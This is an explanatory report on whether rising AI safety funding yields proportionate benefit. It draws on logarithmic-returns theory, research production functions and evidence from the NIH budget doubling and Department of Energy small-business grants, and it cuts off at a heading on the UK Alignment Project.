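Funders expect to commit more than three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, but that need not bring three times the benefit. According to a rule of thumb known as logarithmic returns, a research field gains the same amount each time its total resources double, so each gain takes twice as many resources as the one before. Owen Cotton-Barratt derived this rule in *Areas of endeavour* from a few assumptions about the problems a field has to solve. He wrote the essay for a series on setting research priorities, and it does not deal with AI in particular.

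### Where the logarithm comes from

Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work needed to solve it) and a benefit. He assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones. He also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others.

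Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about £1 million each, ten that cost about £10 million and ten that cost about £100 million, and researchers start with the easiest. The first ten cost £10 million, the next ten £100 million and the last ten £1 billion. Each group brings about the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the group before. If the difficulties vary smoothly instead of falling into three groups, the same reasoning applies to each doubling, which gives

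$$B=a\ln R+c\qquad\qquad\frac{dB}{dR}=\frac{a}{R}$$

Here $B$ is the total benefit, $R$ is everything invested in the field so far, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. Each doubling of $R$ adds $a\ln 2$, or about $0.69a$, to $B$. The marginal return is $a/R$, so a field that has already received ten times as much money gets a tenth as much benefit from the next pound.

Researchers rarely know which problems are the easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also looked at two extremes. If they knew everything, they would start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to work. These ratios also range over several orders of magnitude, so the returns are again roughly logarithmic. If they knew nothing, they might divide their resources equally among all the problems. He modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. After 1,000 units of work, the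 marginal return was about a quarter of what it had been after 200 units, while the logarithm predicts a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, while the logarithm predicts 2, because few problems were left and each got more attention. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He doubts that real fields behave this way, since research usually raises new questions.

The rule fails at the start of a field, where it implies an infinite return on the first pound, and at the end, when the problems run out.

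Cotton-Barratt tested the rule by checking whether results grow linearly when resources grow exponentially, as they should if returns are logarithmic. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries and inferred logarithmic returns from it. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly linearly, although spending on drug research has grown exponentially. Manufacturing costs, which tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles, fit the rule with some added assumptions. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones.

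This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Cotton-Barratt notes that drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons, and that a count of leading contributors may be a poor measure of progress. When resources grow steadily for decades, it's also hard to separate the effects of money and time. None of his examples involves a field whose budget tripled in a year.

Alignment research may not fit his assumptions either. If most of the benefit depends on one very hard problem, such as controlling systems far more capable than people, solving many easier ones will bring little benefit. Cotton-Barratt argues separately that for a single problem of unknown difficulty, the *expected* benefit is still often logarithmic. Suppose solving the problem will take between $1 billion and $1,024 billion in total, and each of the ten doublings in that range is equally likely to be the one that solves it.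 Each doubling then adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. The rule would be a reasonable guide before the money is spent, even though a funder could spend $500 billion and get nothing.

### What a tripling of the budget would buy

The funder bulletin's totals for its summer edition rose from $0.55 billion in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026. Treating these annual figures as $R$ gives

$$\log_2\frac{1.8}{0.55}\approx 1.7\ \text{doublings}$$

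Another gain of the same size would take another 1.7 doublings, to about $5.9 billion a year. The first gain costs an extra $1.25 billion a year and the second an extra $4.1 billion.

But in Cotton-Barratt's rule, $R$ is everything spent so far, because a solved problem stays solved. Suppose funders had spent a total of $0.75 billion before 2025 (an invented figure), they pay out commitments straight away, and spending stays at $1.8 billion a year from 2026 onwards.

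| Year | Spent in the year ($ billion) | Total so far ($ billion) | Doublings during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.55 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| 2026 | 1.80 | 3.10 | 1.25 |
| 2027 | 1.80 | 4.90 | 0.66 |
| 2028 | 1.80 | 6.70 | 0.45 |

If the rule applies to cumulative spending, 2026 brings 1.25 doublings instead of 1.7. The field could achieve the same gain again by keeping its budget at $1.8 billion a year for about two and a half years. If the rule applies to annual budgets instead, the field would need $5.9 billion a year. The cumulative version also implies that a constant budget achieves less each year, which a comparison of annual budgets would not show.

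The truth may lie between the two versions. Some work on older language models will be of little use for later ones, and if past research loses its value quickly, the total that matters is close to recent spending. The result also depends on whose spending is counted. If companies also spent $1 billion on safety in each of 2025 and 2026, annual spending would rise from $1.55 billion to $2.8 billion, which is only 0.85 of a doubling.

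The rule does not give the value of a doubling. For medicine, Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from past progress. If research resources grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase yields about 0.6 months and a doubling yields about 14 months. Nobody has comparable data on the risk from AI, so $a$ has to come from judgement.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

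Economists who study growth use a more flexible formula, often called the research production function:

$$\dot A=\delta S^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

$A$ is the stock of knowledge, $\dot A$ is the amount added each year, $S$ is the current research effort and $\delta$ is a constant. The parameter $\lambda$ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much new knowledge in a year, but if it is 0.5 they produce only 41% more. The parameter $\phi$ (phi) describes how past findings affect new ones. It is positive if earlier work provides useful tools and methods, and negative if earlier researchers have taken the easiest ideas.

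*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence on $\phi$. It measures research productivity across the American economy by dividing the growth rate of some useful quantity, such as crop yields, by the number of researchers that research spending could have employed. To double the density of computer chips every two years, companies needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. For the economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

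Bloom and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is 1. Their estimates then imply these values of $\phi$.

| Area | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Implied $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | −0.1 |
| Wheat yields, one of two measures | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | −2.7 |
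| Cotton yields, one of two measures | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | 1.9 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, even though past findings helped chip research much more. The fall was faster because the number of chip researchers grew very quickly. A steep fall in productivity is therefore not a good enough reason to stop funding a field.

The fall also depends on how one measures ideas. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a proportional improvement, and concede that it might be more accurate to ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If a field's yield rises by two bushels an acre every year, its absolute progress is constant but its percentage growth falls. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why proportional growth should be the benchmark. This objection is even stronger for alignment, which has no agreed unit for measuring ideas.

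Estimates of $\lambda$ vary widely. Bloom and colleagues chose 1 partly because they weight researchers by pay, which already allows for less talented recruits. They also expect more duplication when a field doubles in a year than when it grows gradually. Sequeira and Neves combined earlier estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020) and got an average of about 0.2, but found some evidence of publication bias. At 0.2, doubling the effort produces only 15% more new knowledge in a year.

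Neves and Sequeira (2018) reached a more hopeful result for the other parameter, $\phi$, in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*. They found an average just under 1 across the studies they combined, compared with −2.4 for the American economy in the table. Part of this gap comes from the choice of $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 in the calculation for the whole economy raises $\phi$ to about −0.1, because duplication then explains much of the fall in productivity. The rest of the gap may reflect different measures of knowledge, since many of the combined studies use patents.

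For a single year's budget, $\lambda$ determines how quickly returns fall. The next table applies several values of $\lambda$ to the rise from $0.55 billion to $1.8 billion, treating all the money as research effort.

| $\lambda$ | New knowledge per year after the rise | Budget for a second gain of the same size | Marginal return left after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times as much | $3.1 billion | 100% |
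| 0.75 | 2.4 times | $3.3 billion | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | $3.8 billion | 71% |
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | $4.7 billion | 57% |
| Logarithm | depends on $a$ and $c$ | $5.9 billion | 50% |

These curves approach the logarithm as $\lambda$ falls towards zero. For any value above zero, the marginal return falls more slowly than it would under the logarithm. At zero, extra researchers add nothing, and below zero they hinder each other.

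Over the long run, returns also depend on $\phi$. If research effort grows steadily and $\phi$ is below 1, then 1% more effort eventually produces $\lambda/(1-\phi)$ per cent more knowledge. Bloom and colleagues' values for the whole economy give 0.29. Values near the averages in the two combined studies, 0.2 for $\lambda$ and 0.9 for $\phi$, give 2, which means increasing returns. Changing $\phi$ from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the result to 1, and changing it to zero gives 0.2. So a sudden surge of money could be mostly wasted on duplicated work, even in a field where slow, sustained growth would produce large gains.

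These results concern the amount of knowledge, but a ministry cares about the reduction in risk. If equal proportional increases in knowledge reduce risk by equal amounts, long-run returns are again logarithmic for any $\phi$ below 1. If the first few findings remove most of the risk, returns diminish faster than logarithmically.

### Why returns might rise

The rule's assumptions leave out fixed costs, such as the secure computers that a new laboratory needs before its first experiment. A field can have fixed costs too. Once somebody has built and checked a benchmark, every other team can use it, which makes the next experiment cheaper. Shared tools like this raise $\phi$ in the research production function.

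Thresholds can have a similar effect. Suppose that a safeguard needs five components costing £10 million each, and does nothing unless all five work. The whole benefit then comes from the last £10 million. This would justify a large budget if a funder knew where the threshold was. But if the threshold could be anywhere between £10 million and £10 billion, the expected benefit rises gradually with spending, as in the argument about a single problem of unknown difficulty.

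Small, young fields may also have better returns than mature ones. In Bloom and colleagues' data on cancer, research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Alignment research could still be in the rising phase, but nobody can tell in advance when a field will peak. Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern for young fields is weaker support, because returns still diminish under it. Each doubling of resources reduces the marginal return to 71% of what it was, compared with 50% if every doubling yields the same benefit.

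Returns may also improve over time without the field growing. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, partly because better AI systems have given safety researchers useful tools. This is a reason to spend more now than a few years ago, but it doesn't show that a second billion would achieve more than the first.

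### Why extra money could do harm

Diminishing returns are still positive, but some safety work could raise the risk. Methods for making a model follow instructions also make it more useful, and a company can sell a more useful model sooner. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%. It estimates the chance at 3% and holds the system back. Safety researchers then reduce the chance to 0.9%, and the company releases the system. The research made the system safer but raised the public's risk from zero to 0.9%.

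This argument depends on whether the research changes the company's decision to release the system. If the company or a competitor would have released it at a 3% risk anyway, the same research reduces the risk by more than two thirds. The example is also more worrying if the company underestimates the danger or ignores harm to people other than its owners and customers. Funding research that companies would have done anyway has less effect on the risk, good or bad, because the grant hardly changes how much of it gets done.

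Grants can also damage a field's reputation if politicians or scientists come to see them as wasteful, and large grants create jobs that are hard to end. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, a reader said that the funder's grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Whether that is fair depends on what OpenAI would have done without the money. Cotton-Barratt's rule omits all these harms because it gives each solved problem a benefit, so the total can only rise.

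### Attempts to estimate the return directly

*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* introduced an interactive tool on the Global Priorities Project's website that also uses Cotton-Barratt's method. The user estimates the total existential risk from highly capable AI, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the safety community would avert, and the eventual size of that community. The tool then estimates the chance that one extra person averts a catastrophe.

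Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 10%, that doubling the community averts a tenth of it, and that the community will have 10,000 people. Doubling it then lowers the risk by one percentage point, or an average of one in a million for each person added. If returns are logarithmic, the first person added lowers the risk by more than the average, about 1.4 in a million.

All three inputs are judgements. One reader said the tool had replaced one confusing question with two others. Another thought the people who join early matter most, so the eventual size is a poor guide. The post replied that this would probably change the answer by less than a factor of ten, and it expects the tool to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. It suggests looking for other work if the chance is much worse than one in 10 billion. An estimate of one in a million would meet that threshold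 even if it were a thousand times too high. As with Hilton's headcount, that may be precise enough for choosing a career but not for setting a public budget.

Cotton-Barratt planned a fuller model. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* reports that the institute recommended a grant of $119,670 for the work. The project's abstract, which the institute also published, proposes a model of how cost-effective extra resources would be under different scenarios, with diminishing returns. Some of the model's numbers were to come from existing forecasts and historical cases, and others from experts.

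A later calculator, in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, assumes that each doubling of safety staff reduces the risk by 7%. If that means 7% of whatever risk remains, a grant that added 50 people to 1,100, which is 0.064 of a doubling, would lower the risk by about 0.46%, for example from 10% to 9.95%. Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the 7% figure. If a doubling reduced the risk by 0.7% instead, the same 50 people would achieve about a tenth as much.

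Some models avoid the problem by estimating only how much research a programme produces. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares a prize, a workshop and a social event by the "quality-adjusted research years" they produce. This may help in choosing between similar programmes, but it doesn't show how much the extra research lowers the risk.

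In 2022, two researchers posted a more ambitious model on the Effective Altruism Forum. It calculates how quickly funders should spend their capital to maximise the chance that advanced AI goes well. In the model, money buys research and influence over AI developers, both of which lose some of their value over time. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so returns can rise before they fall. The best spending rate was between 5% and 35% of capital a year, depending on how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard safety turns out to be. The researchers thought funders were spending at most 3%.

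The model has about 40 inputs, many of them guesses. For research, the counterpart of $\lambda$ is 0.3, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 0.6. The chance of success if advanced AI arrived that year is set at 10%, which is also a judgement. An economist who reviewed the model thought the general approach was sound for a single large funder, but found mistakes that he believed made the numbers unreliable. In one place, the value of spending seemed to depend on whether the user entered money in dollars or millions of dollars. The researchers replied that this did not affect their main results. Another reader pointed out that the model assumes an endless supply of projects of gradually declining quality, when only a limited number might be worth funding.

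Funders can judge marginal value more practically, by looking at the applications they nearly accepted. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it can typically recommend that outside donors fund grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. It did not publish a calculation, so the range is a judgement by experienced staff, who also want to attract those donors.

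Coefficient gives four reasons. Good Ventures declines to fund some strong opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. Some organisations need money from several sources to be credible or independent. Other funders may notice what Coefficient has missed. AI safety receives too little money for the size of the risk. Only the first three could explain why an outside donor's grant does more than Good Ventures' next one, because a shortage across the whole field raises the value of both.

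The second reason includes an implicit match. An organisation that wants no more than half its money from Good Ventures can accept another dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it receives from someone else. The donor deserves credit for only part of what the second dollar achieves, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else. Suppose that Good Ventures' marginal grant produces 1 unit of benefit per dollar and the matched organisation produces 1.5. The donor's dollar adds 1.5 units and the match adds 0.5, for a total of 2, rather than the 3 that would come from counting the whole match.

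The claim is also about Good Ventures' marginal spending, which depends on what its advisers have time to assess. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually sits in an account for another year. If so, giving Coefficient another $10 million may buy very little in the short term, even when there are good projects to fund.

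A reader of the post named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million productively. The Coefficient staff member replied that some groups are waiting for an assessment or trying to attract other funders, while others could do useful work with more money but would fall short of Coefficient's standard for returns. A grant below that standard might still reduce risk, and a ministry with its own assessors could reasonably make it. Coefficient has not published the standard, so the ministry would have to judge for itself how much lower a return to accept.

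## What the doubling of US medical research funding showed

Between 1998 and 2003 the US Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, and then almost stopped increasing it. This is the best-known case of a research field growing quickly and then stopping. The budget increase alone doesn't show how much research the extra money bought, because nobody can observe the same years without it. Economists have learned more from grant records, by comparing researchers and topics that received money with similar ones that did not.

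### Five years of growth and then a freeze

*Doubling Down*, an article on whether large increases in the NIH budget lead to better medicine, puts the budget at about $14 billion in 1998 and $27 billion in 2003. In 2020 dollars, it rose from $22 billion to $38 billion, an increase of 73%, or about 12% a year. Powerful legislators in both parties supported the increase, as did universities and disease advocacy groups.

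Universities expanded their laboratories and hired young researchers. Then the government froze the budget, so its value fell with inflation. At 3% inflation, a frozen budget loses 14% of its value in five years. Scientists kept submitting more applications, nearly twice as many in 2007 as in 1998. About 30% of applications succeeded during the doubling, but only about 20% did three years after it ended.

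Success rates can fall sharply even without a budget cut. NIH grants usually last several years, and the agency pays for them out of each year's budget, so most of next year's money is already promised. Suppose an agency makes four-year grants that each cost £1 million a year, and its budget doubles over five years.

| Year | Budget (£ million) | Already promised (£ million) | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
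| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 | 132 | 90 | 42 |
| 3 | 152 | 107 | 45 |
| 4 | 174 | 127 | 47 |
| 5 | 200 | 134 | 66 |
| 6 (budget frozen) | 200 | 158 | 42 |

The number of new grants falls by more than a third in the first year of the freeze. If 165 people apply in both years, the success rate drops from 40% to 25%. A funder would avoid this drop by setting aside the full cost of each grant at the start.

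The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen argue in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the doubling did not seem to produce "a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research" and made some existing problems worse, especially for younger researchers. Their judgement about quality is hard to test, since medical research can take decades to produce benefits. The evidence on careers is stronger. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant had been rising for years and was in the early forties by the end of the doubling, so five years of rapid funding growth had not reversed the trend.

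A boom can leave young scientists worse off because the number of job openings depends on how fast the field is growing, as well as on its size. For example, a field with 1,000 laboratory heads might lose 30 to retirement each year and add 100 new posts a year while its budget is growing. That makes 130 vacancies a year, which fall to 30 when growth stops. The doctoral students whom the bigger laboratories took on during the boom then compete for less than a quarter as many posts. Someone who started a six-year doctorate in 1999 would have finished in 2005, two years into the freeze.

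Freeman and Van Reenen describe such losses as adjustment costs, the costs of changing a field's size rather than running it at a given size. Economists usually assume that these costs rise faster than the speed of the change. If adding $n$ researchers in a year costs £1,000 × $n^2$ in disruption and supervision, adding 100 in one year costs £10 million, while adding 20 a year for five years costs £2 million in total. A sudden halt brings further costs, because institutions have hired people and built laboratories for growth that does not come. Freeman and Van Reenen also want funders to favour younger researchers, because a grant trains its recipient and a young scientist has more years left to use the training.

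### Comparing applicants near the funding cutoff

Simply comparing researchers who won a grant with those who did not usually exaggerates the grant's effect, because reviewers try to pick the better researchers, who would have published more anyway. Following the same laboratory over time reduces this bias but does not remove it. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* used this approach and found no significant change in productivity before the money arrived, but it warns that NIH may direct grants to laboratories that are about to become more productive.

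A method called regression discontinuity avoids much of this bias by using the funding cutoff. Suppose a funder scores every application out of 100 and funds those that score 70 or more. Successful applicants publish an average of 20 papers over the next five years and rejected applicants publish 12, a difference of eight. An economist would then do the following:

1. Collect the scores of all applicants, including those whom the funder rejected, and count everyone's later papers.
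2. Keep only the applicants near the cutoff, say those with scores from 65 to 75.
3. Fit a line on each side of the cutoff to show how the number of papers rises with the score.
4. Extend both lines to 70 and measure the gap between them.

If the lines reach a score of 70 at 15.5 and 14.5 papers, the grant adds one paper. The other seven papers in the raw difference arise because the funder chose stronger applicants. The method works because applicants who score 69 are much like those who score 70, since reviewers can't measure quality precisely enough to separate them. It fails if applicants can push their own scores over the cutoff, or if officials set the cutoff after seeing which of their favourites it would include.

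Real funders do not always follow their own ranking. If 80% of applicants just above the line get a grant and so do 20% of those just below it, the gap in papers has to be divided by the gap in the chance of funding:

$$\text{effect of a grant}=\frac{\bar Y_{\text{above}}-\bar Y_{\text{below}}}{P_{\text{above}}-P_{\text{below}}}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average number of papers at the cutoff, approached from each side, and $P$ is the chance of receiving a grant. If the gap in papers were 0.6 and the gap in the chance of a grant were also 0.6, a grant would add 0.6 divided by 0.6, or one paper.

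*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied all applications for NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. It found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. This implies researchers would have produced about 14 publications without the grant. The additional publication therefore cost about $1.7 million, compared with an average of $113,000 if the grant is divided by all 15 publications.

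Jacob and Lefgren think the effect is small because researchers compete for funds from many sources, and those who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere. If rejected applicants raise an average of $1.2 million from other funders, winners have only $0.5 million more than they do, and the extra publication costs $0.5 million. The other funders also have $1.2 million less for other researchers, and the comparison leaves out the papers those researchers would have written. So the result shows how little winning a particular grant changed the winner's own output, and probably understates what the money did for the field.

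*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of UK awards, found a similar result using a weaker method. It weighted successful and unsuccessful applicants so that the two groups had similar recorded characteristics. The winners later had more research income, but the groups did not differ significantly in publications or citations. This method cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as the quality of applicants' ideas. If the winners had better ideas, the true effect of the awards on publications would be even lower than the study estimated.

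### Grants to small energy companies

The same method has shown much larger effects in a US Department of Energy programme for small companies. Companies first apply for a Phase 1 grant of up to $150,000 to spend about nine months testing whether an idea works. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million over two years.

Officials rank the applicants in each competition, about 11 on average. A separate office decides how many awards to make, usually one or two, and the officials do not know that number when they rank. Whether the company in second place wins is therefore largely a matter of luck. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019) uses 5,021 ranked applications from 428 competitions between 1995 and 2013. The department keeps the ranks secret, and Howell had to become an unpaid employee to use them.

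An earlier version of the work, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), found that a Phase 1 grant raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), also reports that the grant about doubled the chance of venture capital. Nine more of every hundred grantees raised venture capital than would have without the grant, so each extra one cost about $1.7 million in grants. Dividing the budget by all the grantees that raised venture capital would give about $790,000, less than half that amount.

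The size of the effect on patents is less certain. Howell measures it by later citations to a company's patents, and finds that a Phase 1 grant increased these by about 250% from an average of 12. The National Academies, describing the 2017 version, give an increase of at least 30%. Most companies in the data have no patents after applying and a few have many, so the result depends heavily on how the statistical model treats those few. Concluding that the grants increased patenting is safer than relying on either number.

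Howell also concluded that the department would get more from many small, early grants than from fewer large ones. The Phase 2 grant doubled a company's patent citations, from an average of 20, but it cost far more. By her 2019 figures, Phase 1 brings 30 extra citations for $150,000, or 200 per million dollars, ten times the 20 per million for Phase 2. But if Phase 1 raised citations by only 30%, it brought 24 per million, hardly more than Phase 2. This calculation doesn't refute her conclusion, because a model that gives a smaller estimate for Phase 1 may also give a smaller one for Phase 2, but it does mean the tenfold advantage is too uncertain to base a budget on.

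Other evidence supports her view. Phase 2 had no statistically significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. However, there were too few applicants for a comparison at the cutoff, and the method Howell used instead tends to favour the winners. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, according to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Howell found that these included just over half of the winners that had raised venture capital. The department therefore chose its Phase 2 winners from a group that many of the most promising companies had left.

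The officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed, once Howell allowed for who had won a grant. If that is right, the next company on the list is as good a prospect as the last one funded, and the department could fund more applicants in each competition without choosing worse companies. This is the opposite of the imaginary fund, which had ten strong applications and a weak eleventh. Reviewers may be better at ranking alignment proposals than these officials were at ranking energy companies, but a funder should check before assuming that every proposal below its cutoff is poor.

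The grants seem to have worked by letting companies build and test prototypes, which persuaded investors. Howell found little sign that investors treated the award itself as a mark of quality. The effects were larger for young companies, and the effect on patent citations fell by 20% with each earlier award from the same government scheme. Paying newcomers to try out an alignment idea and then show the results to larger funders might work similarly, but nobody has measured this.

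### Extra money for a whole research area

Comparing applicants who won grants with those who didn't misses the grants' effects on everyone else. Other scientists may use a discovery that a grant funded, which the comparison doesn't credit to the grant. A winning laboratory may also hire researchers away from a losing one, which makes the grant look more effective than it was. Comparing whole areas of research reduces both problems.

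Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used NIH's funding rules to do this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*. Panels of scientists review and rank applications in their own field. But the money belongs to institutes, most of which are responsible for particular diseases or parts of the body, and each institute funds its applications roughly in rank order until its budget runs out. Suppose two applications both rank in the best 17% of their panels, but one belongs to an institute that can afford the best 20% and the other to an institute that can afford only the best 15%. Only the first is funded, although the reviewers thought equally well of both.

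Over many applications, such accidents give some areas more money than others of similar promise. Azoulay and colleagues then traced the money from grants to scientific papers, and from papers to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies. They estimated that another $10 million for an area led to between two and three additional patents, or roughly $3 million to $5 million each. The estimate includes patents from companies that never received a grant, and it already accounts for any private research that public money displaced. But patents are a rough measure of health benefits, because a patent may protect an important drug or nothing that anyone sells.

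Political changes to budgets can serve the same purpose. *Public Research Funding and Scientific Productivity* (Sattari and Weinberg, 2018) uses data on 137,499 lead researchers over 31 years. Each researcher typically depends on a few of NIH's 27 institutes and centres, whose budgets rise and fall with political priorities. If Congress gives much more to cancer than to kidney disease, researchers who started out in cancer get an increase unrelated to their own merit. This is closer than a funding cutoff to the question a ministry faces, because it measures the effect of changing a whole budget.

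### Higher pay and new topics

A large budget increase also makes researchers more expensive, as Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending pays salaries, and scientists take years to train, so extra government money partly goes to paying much the same people more. Using American wage data, Goolsbee estimated that ignoring this effect makes research policy look 30% to 50% more effective than it is. On that basis, a £10 million increase buys about as much extra research as £6.7 million to £7.7 million would if salaries stayed the same.

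How much goes into pay depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by one per cent. If $E$ is the total salary bill, $w$ is pay, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of supply, then

$$E=wL,\qquad L\propto w^{\varepsilon}\quad\Rightarrow\quad L\propto E^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

Doubling the salary bill then has these effects.

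| Elasticity of supply | More researchers | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |
| 4 | 74% | 15% |

The supply of researchers usually responds less to higher pay in the first year than over ten years, because the students attracted by it take time to train. A gradual increase in funding therefore buys more researchers than a sudden doubling for the same money. Higher pay can also be useful in itself, by keeping people in research or attracting better ones. Howell found that Phase 1 grants raised employment by 19% and wages by 11%, but could not tell from her data how much of the wage increase paid for more skilled staff.

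A funder can also expand a field by persuading established scientists to change subject. Kyle Myers studied this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using NIH competitions that invite proposals on a specified topic. Scientists could enter these or keep seeking money for their usual work. Myers compared the topics with each scientist's earlier research to estimate how much money it took to change their direction. Even a small change required a substantial amount. But he also found that more productive scientists may pursue these targeted grants, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

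This suggests starting with subjects close to alignment. An academic who already studies how neural networks represent information may need only a modest grant to work on interpretability for safety, while a specialist in databases may need several years of support. Myers's findings also give a ministry reason not to take an academic's new project title as proof of a new subject, because some applicants will describe their existing work in new words if changing direction is hard.

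### How far the comparison with alignment holds

As in medicine, a new doctoral student in alignment takes years to become an independent researcher. Funding for AI safety is also growing much faster than NIH's budget, which rose 14% a year during the doubling, before adjusting for inflation. Funders forecast that AI safety funding will more than triple between 2025 and 2026. Most of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, and if it stopped increasing its grants, young alignment researchers could suffer as young biologists did when Congress froze NIH's budget.

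AI safety's small size makes fast growth easier in one way, because its perhaps 600 to a few thousand full-time technical researchers can be added to from the much larger number of people in machine learning. NIH already funded much of its own field and had few comparable neighbouring fields to recruit from. But a small field also has fewer people who can supervise newcomers, and each of them can teach only a limited number at once.

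Salaries at AI companies matter more than industry pay did in Goolsbee's data. A modest public budget will not raise what OpenAI or Google DeepMind pay, so public funders must either match those salaries or fund researchers who prefer to work elsewhere. If funding were then frozen, junior machine learning researchers would suffer less than young biologists did, because they can usually find well-paid jobs, but many of them would stop working on safety.

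Publications and patents measure alignment research less well than medical research, because so much alignment work never reaches a journal or conference. A rejected applicant who joins Anthropic and does valuable safety research there may publish nothing, and a study based on papers would count this as a failure. A five-year follow-up like Jacob and Lefgren's also suits alignment poorly, because the models that researchers study are replaced within months and the results would describe work on AI systems no longer in use.

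These problems affect what an alignment funder would have to record if it wanted to repeat the studies.

| Method | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Comparison at the cutoff, as in Jacob and Lefgren, and Howell | Every applicant's score, the cutoff in each round, any awards made out of order, and the later work and other funding of those rejected |
| Accidents in funding rules, as in Azoulay and colleagues | A fixed list of research topics, each panel's rankings, each programme's cutoff, and links from grants to findings to safeguards that developers use |
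| Budget changes, as in Sattari and Weinberg | Each researcher's original field, yearly budgets by programme, and the reasons for each change |
| Effect on pay, as in Goolsbee | Salaries by role and experience over several years, at companies as well as grantees |
| Cost of changing topic, as in Myers | The earlier work of people who applied and of people who could have, and the size and subject of every call for proposals |

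Even with perfect records, small numbers limit what a funder can learn. A common rule for experiments says that each of the two groups needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\delta$ is the true difference between the groups and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If researchers' output over the period varies by five papers and a grant adds one, each group needs 400 people. The total of 800 is more than all the technical staff in McAleese's table, and a comparison at a cutoff needs more people still. If a grant adds five papers, 16 in each group would be enough. An alignment funder could therefore detect a very large effect by itself, but it would have to combine data with other funders to detect one as small as Jacob and Lefgren's.

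A lottery near the cutoff would make better use of a small number of applicants. Suppose reviewers clearly favour 30 applications, clearly reject 100 and can't agree how to rank the 40 in between, and the budget can fund 20 of those 40. Choosing the 20 by lot does little harm if the reviewers can't tell the 40 apart, and it creates two groups that differ only by chance. Howell notes that public agencies resist awarding research grants at random. A funder that dislikes lotteries can still keep its scores, as AISI could for the UK Alignment Project, and ask every applicant for permission to follow their later work. It has to ask before announcing the results, because rejected applicants have little reason to agree afterwards.

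## The first round of the UK Alignment Project

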